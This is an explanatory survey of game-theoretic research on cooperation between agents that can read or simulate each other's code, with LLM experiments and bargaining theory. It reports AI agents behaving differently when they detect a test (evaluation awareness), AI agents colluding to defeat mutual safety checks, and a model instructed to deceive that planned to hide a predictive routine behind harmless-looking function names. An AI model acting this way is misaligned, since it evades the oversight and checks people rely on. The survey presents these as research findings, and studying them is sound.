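The result for Alice and Bobble also depends on her learning the system's actual move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each move. In its version, cooperation earns each side $20,000, while defection costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she'll trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120, or 83.3%, of the time, so the robot's owner, Bob, has no reason to choose a higher rate. At that rate,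 Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is zero, and she can't recover the cost of the simulation. She therefore doesn't simulate, and the outcome is the same as if she couldn't.

Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85, or about 88%, of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to make the robot cooperate that often. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit.

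### When proof meets simulation

A player who submits a proof-based program might face one that relies on simulation. Oesterheld shows that the two kinds can cooperate. Consider DupocBot against grounded FairBot. Leaving aside the limit on proof length, the argument is:

1. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
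3. So if there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. DupocBot finds it and cooperates, and grounded FairBot copies it.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here because step 2 already gives that implication.

PrudentBot is harder to satisfy because it requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the probability of defection is at least a threshold θ. If ε is 0.1, the two programs cooperate when θ is 0.9. When θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates only a tenth of the time.

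All four programs cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium, if θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is within the limit above. The players therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, though they must choose compatible values of θ and ε.

### Choosing between proof and simulation

The two methods need different things from the opponent:

| | DupocBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
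| Access needed | Code it can reason about | A program it can run on a chosen input |
| Main cost | Finding a proof | About 1/ε nested runs against its copy |
| Average payoff against DefectBot | 1 | 1 − ε |
| Opponent that never halts | Defects | May never halt |
| Opponent that cooperates 99% of the time | Defects | Cooperates over 99% of the time |

Simulation is more practical than proof search when the opponent is hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which a program may be able to run even if it can't prove anything useful about it. Simulation also treats two programs alike if they behave alike, which a limited proof search may not do.

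But a simulation is informative only if the opponent behaves the same way in it as in the real game. A program that could detect the simulation, perhaps by checking a clock, could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Kovařík and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI agents become more capable. They also note that an opponent might supply false code or change its code after sharing it, which would mislead a proof search as well.

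## How much must agents know about each other?

Proof search and simulation both need the opponent's program, and agents rarely have it. A company doesn't publish the code of its trading system, and people can't read each other's minds. But cooperation requires only that when one player switches to defecting, the other player's move changes often enough to leave the first player worse off.

### Players who might give themselves away

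Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider players who can't see each other's programs but whose plans may leak. Two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward r and being sued costs a large penalty p, so suing dominates. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that with probability ε the other firm will hear of a plan to sue and will sue too. If the other firm would otherwise not sue, suing is worth r − εp and not suing is worth 0, so neither firm sues when εp is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, a leak probability above 5% is enough to deter both firms.

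The same reasoning works for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and expects the other player to do the same. Switching to defection yields 5 if the other player doesn't notice and 1 if the other player notices and defects too. If the other player notices with probability α, the expected payoff from switching is 5 − 4α, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation once α reaches 1/2.

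*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) allows for doubt about whether the other player would have cooperated at all. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The other player intends to cooperate with probability β, but if the first player defects, that intention changes to defection with probability α. Cooperating is then worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so cooperation is rational when αβb is greater than c. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger.

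Many of these experiments are hard to explain this way because they are anonymous and take place over computers, so participants can't notice anything about each other. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where a guilty face can give them away. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies.

On this account, a false belief can sustain cooperation. Unlike program equilibrium, Halpern and Pass's approach doesn't require players to know each other's programs. They ask which strategies are possible if everyone is rational, each player believes that the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategy, and so on. If players may hold any belief about how others would respond, this rules out a strategy only when its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. In the Prisoner's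 Dilemma, cooperating could bring as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so cooperation remains possible, as does defection. A player who knows that no leak can happen has an α of 0 and should still defect.

### One number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each player submits a policy and, before moving, the policy receives a single number instead of the opponent's code. The number measures how different the two policies are, and might come from a trusted mediator. One reason for this design is that full transparency works poorly for neural networks, because at least one network would need to take in another as large as itself.

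The simplest policies cooperate if the reported difference is at most some threshold θ, and otherwise defect. Suppose the reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each policy's reported difference is 1/4 plus its error, so the first cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

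If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If player 1 then lowers its threshold by a small amount x, the reported difference rises by x, so player 1 defects with probability 2x. Player 2's threshold has not changed, so player 2 defects with probability x, half as often as player 1.

Whether this is fast enough depends on the payoffs:

- With 4, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 gains 1 from each of its own defections and loses 3 from each of player 2's. It expects 3 + 2x − 3x = 3 − x, so lowering the threshold doesn't pay.
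- With 5, 3, 1 and 0, it expects 3 + x − 2x², which is 3.125 when x is 1/4. Full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

Partial cooperation is still possible in the second case. If both players submit a threshold of 2/3, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and gets about 2.56, and neither can gain by changing its threshold.

Oesterheld and his co-authors study payoffs of G + 1, G, 1 and 0. If G is at least 2 and the error is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are 0 or lower, so both players always defect, or the thresholds are equal and lie between 0 and the maximum error. If G is 2 and the error instead follows a bell curve, the equilibrium thresholds are equal but can't be above the curve's peak. Half of the errors are larger than the peak value, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

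The paper's main theorem is that, in every two-player game, any combination of strategies that gives both players at least their threat points is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values. It is 0 only if both players have submitted the agreed policies, and each of these policies plays its agreed part when it receives a 0 and punishes when it receives a 1. This is CliqueBot with the comparison moved from the program to the measure. One bit can therefore be enough, but someone has to choose a measure that provides the right bit, and an everyday measure of similarity might not.

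Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a network must produce a complicated function to cooperate and another to defect. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of −1 and mutual defection gives −5. The two networks took turns improving their play against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Twenty-six of those runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

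The first result is unsurprising, because a policy of cooperating only with similar policies earns nothing extra until the opponent uses the same kind of policy. The second shows that learning can preserve some cooperation once it exists. The networks cooperated almost fully after initial training, then lost part of that cooperation while training against each other.

### What the information has to reveal

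Duclaux and colleagues give a more general model, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map", τ, determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If τ always gives probability 1 to the actual program, the game is an ordinary program game. If τ produces the same belief for every program, the players learn nothing and are in effect playing the original game.

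DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will, can be adapted to this kind of input. The adapted version, TauDupocBot, runs the proof search on each program its opponent might be and adds up the probabilities of those that provably cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. At that threshold, the other programs can have a combined probability of up to 20%, and an opponent running one of them can exploit TauDupocBot.

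The central result concerns "undetectable deviations". A player has these if, whatever program the player submits and whatever belief that program receives, the player could get any desired move from another program that looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument is short:

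1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. Player 1 has another program that produces the same belief in player 2's program, but defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 gets 5 instead of 3, so the original programs weren't in equilibrium.

In this game, neither player cooperates in any equilibrium where even one of them can deviate undetectably. That player defects, so the other would get 0 by cooperating and can guarantee at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

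The amount of information a player has about its opponent matters less than the content. A player might know the author, length and programming language of the opponent's program, along with its record in a thousand other games. None of this supports cooperation if a program that defects could have all the same properties.

Testing an opponent's behaviour can fail to reveal when it will defect. Suppose a tester can run the opponent's program but can't read it. In the earlier game, where both players receive a card numbered from 1 to 8, the tester always tries cards 1 to 7 and cooperates with any program that cooperates on all of them. A program that defects only on card 8 passes the test and averages 3.25, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

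Suppose the tester tries only one card, chosen at random after the other player has submitted a program, and cooperates if the program cooperated on it. A program that defects on a fraction q of the cards fails the test with probability q. Its average payoff is 3 − q − q², which is highest when q is 0, so one unpredictable test deters defection here even though seven predictable ones don't.

As with simulation, this works only if the program can't distinguish the test from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

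### How much transparency did simulated programs need?

Duclaux and colleagues then computed equilibria for a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received a probability distribution over possible opponents, which gave more weight to programs that resembled the actual one. In one set of simulations, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most of the library. In the other, they counted as similar if a few edits could turn one program's code into the other's.

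The transparency level, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so a t of 0.5 means that the signal removes 1.5 bits. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With the behaviour-based signal, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution | Lowest t with full cooperation | Bits removed |
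|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The last row follows from the blurring, because below full transparency every belief gives some probability to DefectBot, so a program that requires certainty never cooperates. The code-based signal required less information at a caution level of 0.5 (the threshold was 0.07), but it also required full transparency at a caution level of 1. Once full cooperation became an equilibrium, it remained one at every higher level of transparency. Mutual defection was an equilibrium throughout.

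These thresholds depend on the library. A larger library could contain closer imitations of the cooperative programs, and players would then need more information to tell the imitations from the originals. Some of the outcomes also depend on the unsettled question about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot. If the answer is not the one assumed here, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

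Duclaux and colleagues are interested in preventing cooperation as well as achieving it. Some safety methods have AI agents check each other, and the agents could defeat these methods by colluding. The table gives designers of such methods levels of transparency to stay below.

### How strongly must behaviour respond?

Partial information weakens the connection between one player's program and the other's move. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, measure the strength of this connection directly. Their players have full access to each other, but they choose adjustable numbers, like those inside a neural network, instead of programs. In the simplest version, player 1 chooses θ₁, player 2 chooses θ₂, and player 1 cooperates with probability

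σ(θ₁ + γθ₂).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. Player 2's formula is the same with the two parameters swapped. The number γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter, with γ = 0 meaning no response.

Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. When both start near 0, where each cooperates half the time, they move towards cooperation if γ is above

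γ\* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 5 − 1 − 0) = 3/7, or about 0.43. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, an average of 1.5. The other player's cooperation raises a cooperator's payoff by 3 and a defector's by 4, an average of 3.5. When a player becomes slightly more cooperative, the other player's cooperation rises by γ times as much, so the change raises the first player's payoff if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means γ must be greater than 3/7.

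The threshold applies only near the starting point. As both players become more cooperative, the cost of cooperating approaches 2 and the benefit of the other's cooperation approaches 3, so γ must be at least 2/3 to sustain full cooperation. If γ is 1/2 and the players start with equal parameters near 0, their cooperation rises to two-thirds and stops there, provided the range of parameters is wide enough. The similarity game with the same payoffs had the same limit, because there too one player's behaviour changed half as fast as the other's.

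Todorov and colleagues therefore give a separate test for equilibrium. They fix one player's parameter at its most cooperative value and raise the other's to the same value. If the second player's payoff never falls along the way, it is an equilibrium for both players to use the full range.

A weakness of the model is that the rules set γ. In a program game, a designer can always submit DefectBot, which ignores its opponent. In this model, if γ is above 1 and the opponent has chosen the highest parameter, a player who chooses the lowest one still cooperates more than half the time. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that initially responded 1.5 times as strongly to the other player as to themselves reached high payoffs, but those that started out responding to neither didn't reliably learn a response that supported cooperation.

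### Can language models use an opponent's code?

A language model may be able to predict what a program will do without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 85 of which make random choices. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to check the prediction.

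They also removed clues that didn't come from the logic of the code. One version had no comments and gave the strategies meaningless class names. Another replaced almost every name in the code with a random string. Some of the accuracies were:

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
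| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic, since scrambling the names lowered their scores by only a few points. They did worse on strategies that make random choices. But the opponent in this test always cooperates, so the task resembles predicting FairBot against CooperateBot, which is easier than predicting it against another FairBot.

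In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At every stage, both models submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models could see the code from the previous stage, and each program received its opponent's current code when it ran. The models had one of three instructions:

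- **Selfish:** maximise your score.
- **Cooperative:** maximise your score as cooperatively as you can, without deceiving the opponent, but defend yourself against exploitation.
- **Deceptive:** maximise your score, and mislead the opponent where this helps, including through the way your code looks.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those from cooperative models mostly contained defences against the opponent's previous program and were the most likely to copy parts of it. Deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Selfish models mixed defence with exploitation. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, one deceptive model planned to use harmless-looking function names to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next step.

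Deceptive models didn't score much more than their opponents. Cooperative, selfish and deceptive models all generally did best against cooperative ones. Selfish and deceptive models took only a moderate number of points from cooperative models.

It's hard to tell how much of this was due to transparency. Programs examined their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which needs no access to code. Each match also had ten rounds, so a program could punish a defection in the next round. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reading code would produce cooperation in a one-shot game.

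The same limitation applies to a smaller experiment, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that judged how similar the opponent's text was to their own. In ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 out of 306 times. But the instructions also suggested opening with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat, and the programs faced only each other.

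Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results of their main experiment as approximate program equilibria. Their evidence is a calculation in which types of model that earn more become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, while selfish models took over in the coin game. The calculation compares only the three instructions, so it doesn't show that no other program could do better against the programs the models wrote, as a program equilibrium requires.

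### Do language models cooperate when told they are alike?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a similarity score instead of code. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after learning that they and the other player were 0%, 10%, 20% or up to 100% similar. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores had these effects:

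| Models | Response to a rising score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% of answers for a score of 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed answers throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |

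The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. They rarely expressed concern for the players' total payoff, and they used arguments like Hofstadter's symmetry argument more often as the score rose, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as CDT recommends, and therefore defected even when the score was 100%.

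Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe this reasoning. Let b be the probability that the other player would make the same change as you if you changed your strategy. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if, given b, no change would raise your expected payoff. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, switching from cooperation to defection gives an expected payoff of b + 5(1 − b), compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least 1/2. The calculation is the same as when the other player might notice your defection, except that here your switch is only evidence of the other player's switch and doesn't cause it. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a follower of CDT would therefore defect whatever the value of b.

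The models often cooperated when the score gave them little reason to. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In further tests, the researchers told five models where the score came from, such as a moral reasoning test, a personality test or a comparison of random coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that matching coin tosses were uninformative, and at a score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

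How the score was calculated mattered more. In these games, mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the score was how often two models gave the same answers on a very hard exam, it was low and the average payoff was 1.02. When the same models instead each judged the similarity themselves, after seeing the other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, the average was 1.62. A score based on agreement about moral dilemmas gave an average of 1.73.

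None of this establishes a Nash equilibrium between the models' operators. Suppose an operator's model has a score of 90% with another model that cooperates at that level. The operator could tell the model to answer the exam as before but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The score would stay at 90%, so the other model would still cooperate and the operator would get the temptation payoff. This undetectable deviation is possible as long as the operator can separate the behaviour that determines the score from the model's move in the game.

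## Which cooperative outcome will the agents reach?

Readable code makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other equilibria remain. If each player expects the other to submit DefectBot, both still submit DefectBot and get 1. Players who both want to cooperate may also disagree about the terms. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, programs can sustain an outcome in which Row always cooperates and Column defects 60% of the time. Row would prefer the reverse, and a program that accepts only one of these outcomes will defect against a program that accepts only the other.

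An equilibrium also requires each player to be right about the other's program. Critch and colleagues think this is a lot to assume of designers who can't yet foresee how two given programs will play against each other.

### Two reasonable programs that clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same slot:

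| What the assistants name | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They name different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit one of two programs:

- **Insist** always names Slot 2.
- **Yield** names Slot 1 if player 1's code is "always Slot 1", and otherwise names Slot 2.

Let r be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 choosing Yield. If player 1 submits "always Slot 1", the expected payoff is 3r. If player 1 submits "always Slot 2", the payoff is 1 whether or not player 2 yields. Insisting on Slot 1 is therefore better when r is above 1/3. If player 2 has matching beliefs about player 1, both insist, so the assistants name different slots and both players get 0.

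Each program was the best choice given its player's beliefs, and each could read the other's code. Two players who both submit Yield programs do no better. Neither program finds an unconditional demand in the other's code, so each outputs its own player's favourite slot.

### Symmetry and conventions

In a symmetric game, the players might look for an outcome that treats them alike, but this game has more than one. Tossing a fair coin between Slot 1 and Slot 2 is worth 2 to each player, and Slot 3 is worth only 1 to each. The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues show how two programs could toss such a coin.

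Most games aren't symmetric, and then it's unclear what equal treatment means. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten doesn't change that player's choices, so equal utilities have no special significance. Game theorists have proposed standards of fairness that don't depend on the scale of each player's utilities, but these can conflict. Suppose A and B can divide $10, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every dollar equally, while B values the first five dollars equally and has no use for more.

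- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two players' gains. It gives each player $5.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could hope for. A could hope for $10 and B for $5, so each gets two-thirds of that, or $6.67 for A and $3.33 for B.

If A's program demands $6.67 and B's demands $5, the total is $11.67 and both players get nothing. A convention would prevent this if both designers knew it and expected each other to follow it. Designers who have never been in contact may have no such convention, just as two UDT1.1 programs may break ties in opposite orders.

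### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

A program that refuses every split it considers unfair fails to reach agreement with an honest opponent that has a different standard of fairness, but accepting every split invites worse offers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes accepting an unfair split only if the opponent also gets less than it would from a fair one. Suppose the fair outcome is 12 each, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. The program may then accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent. It should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for its opponent, even though this gives it more, because accepting would reward the opponent for a skewed standard.

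When the total is fixed, a program can get the same effect by rejecting unfair offers at random, a method that a comment under *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* describes. Suppose a proposer offers $4 out of $10 to a responder who thinks $5 is fair. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 6p, which is less than $5 when p is below 5/6. For other offers:

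| Offer | Accept with probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | just under 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | just under 5/7 | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $2 | just under 5/8 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |

The responder loses money by rejecting an offer that has already been made. The rule helps only if the proposer can predict that the responder will follow it, for instance by reading the responder's code.

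A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests a version without a penalty, in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. In the example above, A would get $5 and B $3.33, which wastes $1.67 but is much better than getting nothing. Other commenters object that A would get $5 whatever it claimed, so it would lose nothing by claiming more at B's expense. A small penalty for each extra dollar claimed would fix this.

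The size of the penalty depends on the other responders. Suppose a share e of responders accept any offer, and the rest accept $4 with probability 0.8. Offering $4 then earns the proposer 6e + 4.8(1 − e) = 4.8 + 1.2e, which is more than the $5 from an even split once e is above 1/6. As e rises, the remaining responders have to reject unfair offers more often, so they lose more when they meet an honest opponent with a different standard of fairness.

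### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach keeps the players' demands the same but makes it less harmful when those demands conflict. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change safe if it leaves nobody worse off however the players would otherwise have bargained.

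In their example, two countries send delegates to settle who gets a desert with oil under it. Each delegate can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is always better, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. This leaves the following game:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both delegates demand, their countries go to war. The governments can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, but still reward them according to this table, including −3 each if both demand. Two demands then don't lead to war, and the outcome is actually worth 1 to each country. Each government's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise the other country could keep its army and invade.

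The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. The delegates then make the same demands as before, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. Neither government has to estimate how likely a clash was. For example, if each delegate demands with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

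A change that raises every player's average payoff isn't always safe. Suppose the delegates would otherwise reach payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Switching to (3, 3) raises each player's average from 2 to 3, but the player who would have received 4 gets 1 less.

The players may also prefer different safe improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever one the other side demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. This often still benefits both players, but if both defer, they need a rule for choosing.

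Later work applies the idea more widely. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game a group will play by comparing how the games' outcomes correspond. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe improvements that rely on promises whose breach can be detected afterwards.

### Programs that renegotiate

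DiGiovanni and colleagues build a safe improvement into the programs themselves. Each player writes a default program and adds a procedure for renegotiating with other programs that have one:

1. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. If no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other, play that result.
3. Otherwise, compare the lists of better outcomes that each program would accept.
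4. If the lists overlap, use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, play the default.

In the scheduling example, both programs can still insist on their favourite slots but list Slot 3 as a fallback. Each player then gets 1 instead of 0. Player 1's fallback doesn't reward player 2 for holding out, because player 2 would also get 1 by accepting Slot 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The argument assumes that players know each other's payoffs, don't expect others to punish them for adding fallbacks, and add them when doing so doesn't make them worse off. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) that it also assumes players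 ignore any correlation between their own commitments and other players'. It is therefore an open question what agents following EDT or FDT would do.

The guarantee can't be higher in general. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything, neither will accept a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, although it would give them 2 each. The guarantee doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. An outcome where only one player cooperates is efficient and gives that player 0, so the guaranteed minimum is 0, which is less than the 1 that each player gets from mutual defection.

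*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a problem Lukas Finnveden found in the argument. If a program offers its fallback to anyone willing to renegotiate, the other player risks little by negotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the other player's behaviour might solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed that the formal argument works with that condition.

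### Commitment races

Suppose each player in the scheduling example can either commit to a favourite slot now or wait and see what the other does. If both wait, they toss a coin between Slots 1 and 2:

| | Player 2 commits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Committing is better for a player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wait. Both may therefore commit and get 0, so the players face the original problem again when they choose whether to commit or wait.

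Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences have a general incentive to commit early, because others will adapt to commitments they know about. "Early" means before learning much about the other agents, rather than early in clock time. The agents would all do better if they all thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing first. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They discover the difference only when they meet, and they end up at war.

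Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Suppose a UDT1.1 agent is player 1, and its prior gives Yield a probability of 0.6 and Insist 0.4. The mapping "name Slot 1 whatever the other program is" has an expected payoff of 1.8. A mapping that gives way to Insist has an expected payoff of 1, because Yield then has no reason to concede. The agent therefore adopts the first mapping, so if it meets Insist, it names Slot 1 and gets 0. An agent that updated on the other program's code would name Slot 2 and get 1. Two UDT1.1 agents with priors like this can read each other's code, foresee the clash and still get 0. If the prior put Yield below 1/3, a UDT1.1 agent would give way to Insist.

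One reply is that agents could make their commitments conditional, with each insisting on its demand unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent known to back down in this case encourages others to make high demands.

Renegotiation avoids this by keeping the demand and changing only what happens after a clash. In the table above, the fallback replaces 0, 0 with 1, 1. This also has a drawback, because committing is now at least as good as waiting whatever the other player does. Both players may then commit and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both waited. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises that a fallback can encourage higher demands. It is studying programs that renegotiate only with opponents whose demands don't depend on whether renegotiation is available.

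*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

### Agents with different priors

Two updateless agents with the same prior and the same rule for ranking joint plans could each work out the same plan without communicating. If their priors differ, they may disagree about which plan is best even if they rank outcomes in the same way. In the example with two UDT1.1 agents, each was initially 60% confident that the other would yield. Both learned from reading the code that the other would not yield, but by then each had chosen a mapping that ignored this information.

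Disagreement about outside events can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose player 1 thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening, and player 2 thinks the chance is 10%. They could agree on Slot 1 if it happens and Slot 2 if it doesn't. Each then expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 from a coin toss. But there are many such deals, and player 1 could still hold out for one that gives Slot 1 some chance even if the event doesn't happen.

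## Is it rational to follow the best mapping once you know your input?

A UDT1.1 agent follows the mapping it ranked best beforehand, even if its input shows that a different output would now serve it better. Critics of UDT and FDT think a rational agent would abandon the mapping in that case.

### The box with the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a person who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person to predict which box they would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to a note, she predicted Right. The person is the last one alive in the universe, and nobody will predict their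 choices again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right, while FDT recommends Left. To see why, let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. Two mappings are worth comparing. Both take Left if it is empty, and they differ in what they do if it contains a bomb:

| Choice on seeing a bomb | Chance of seeing one | Cost if so | Average cost |
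|---|---|---|---|
| Left | ε | D | εD |
| Right | 1 − ε | $100 | almost $100 |

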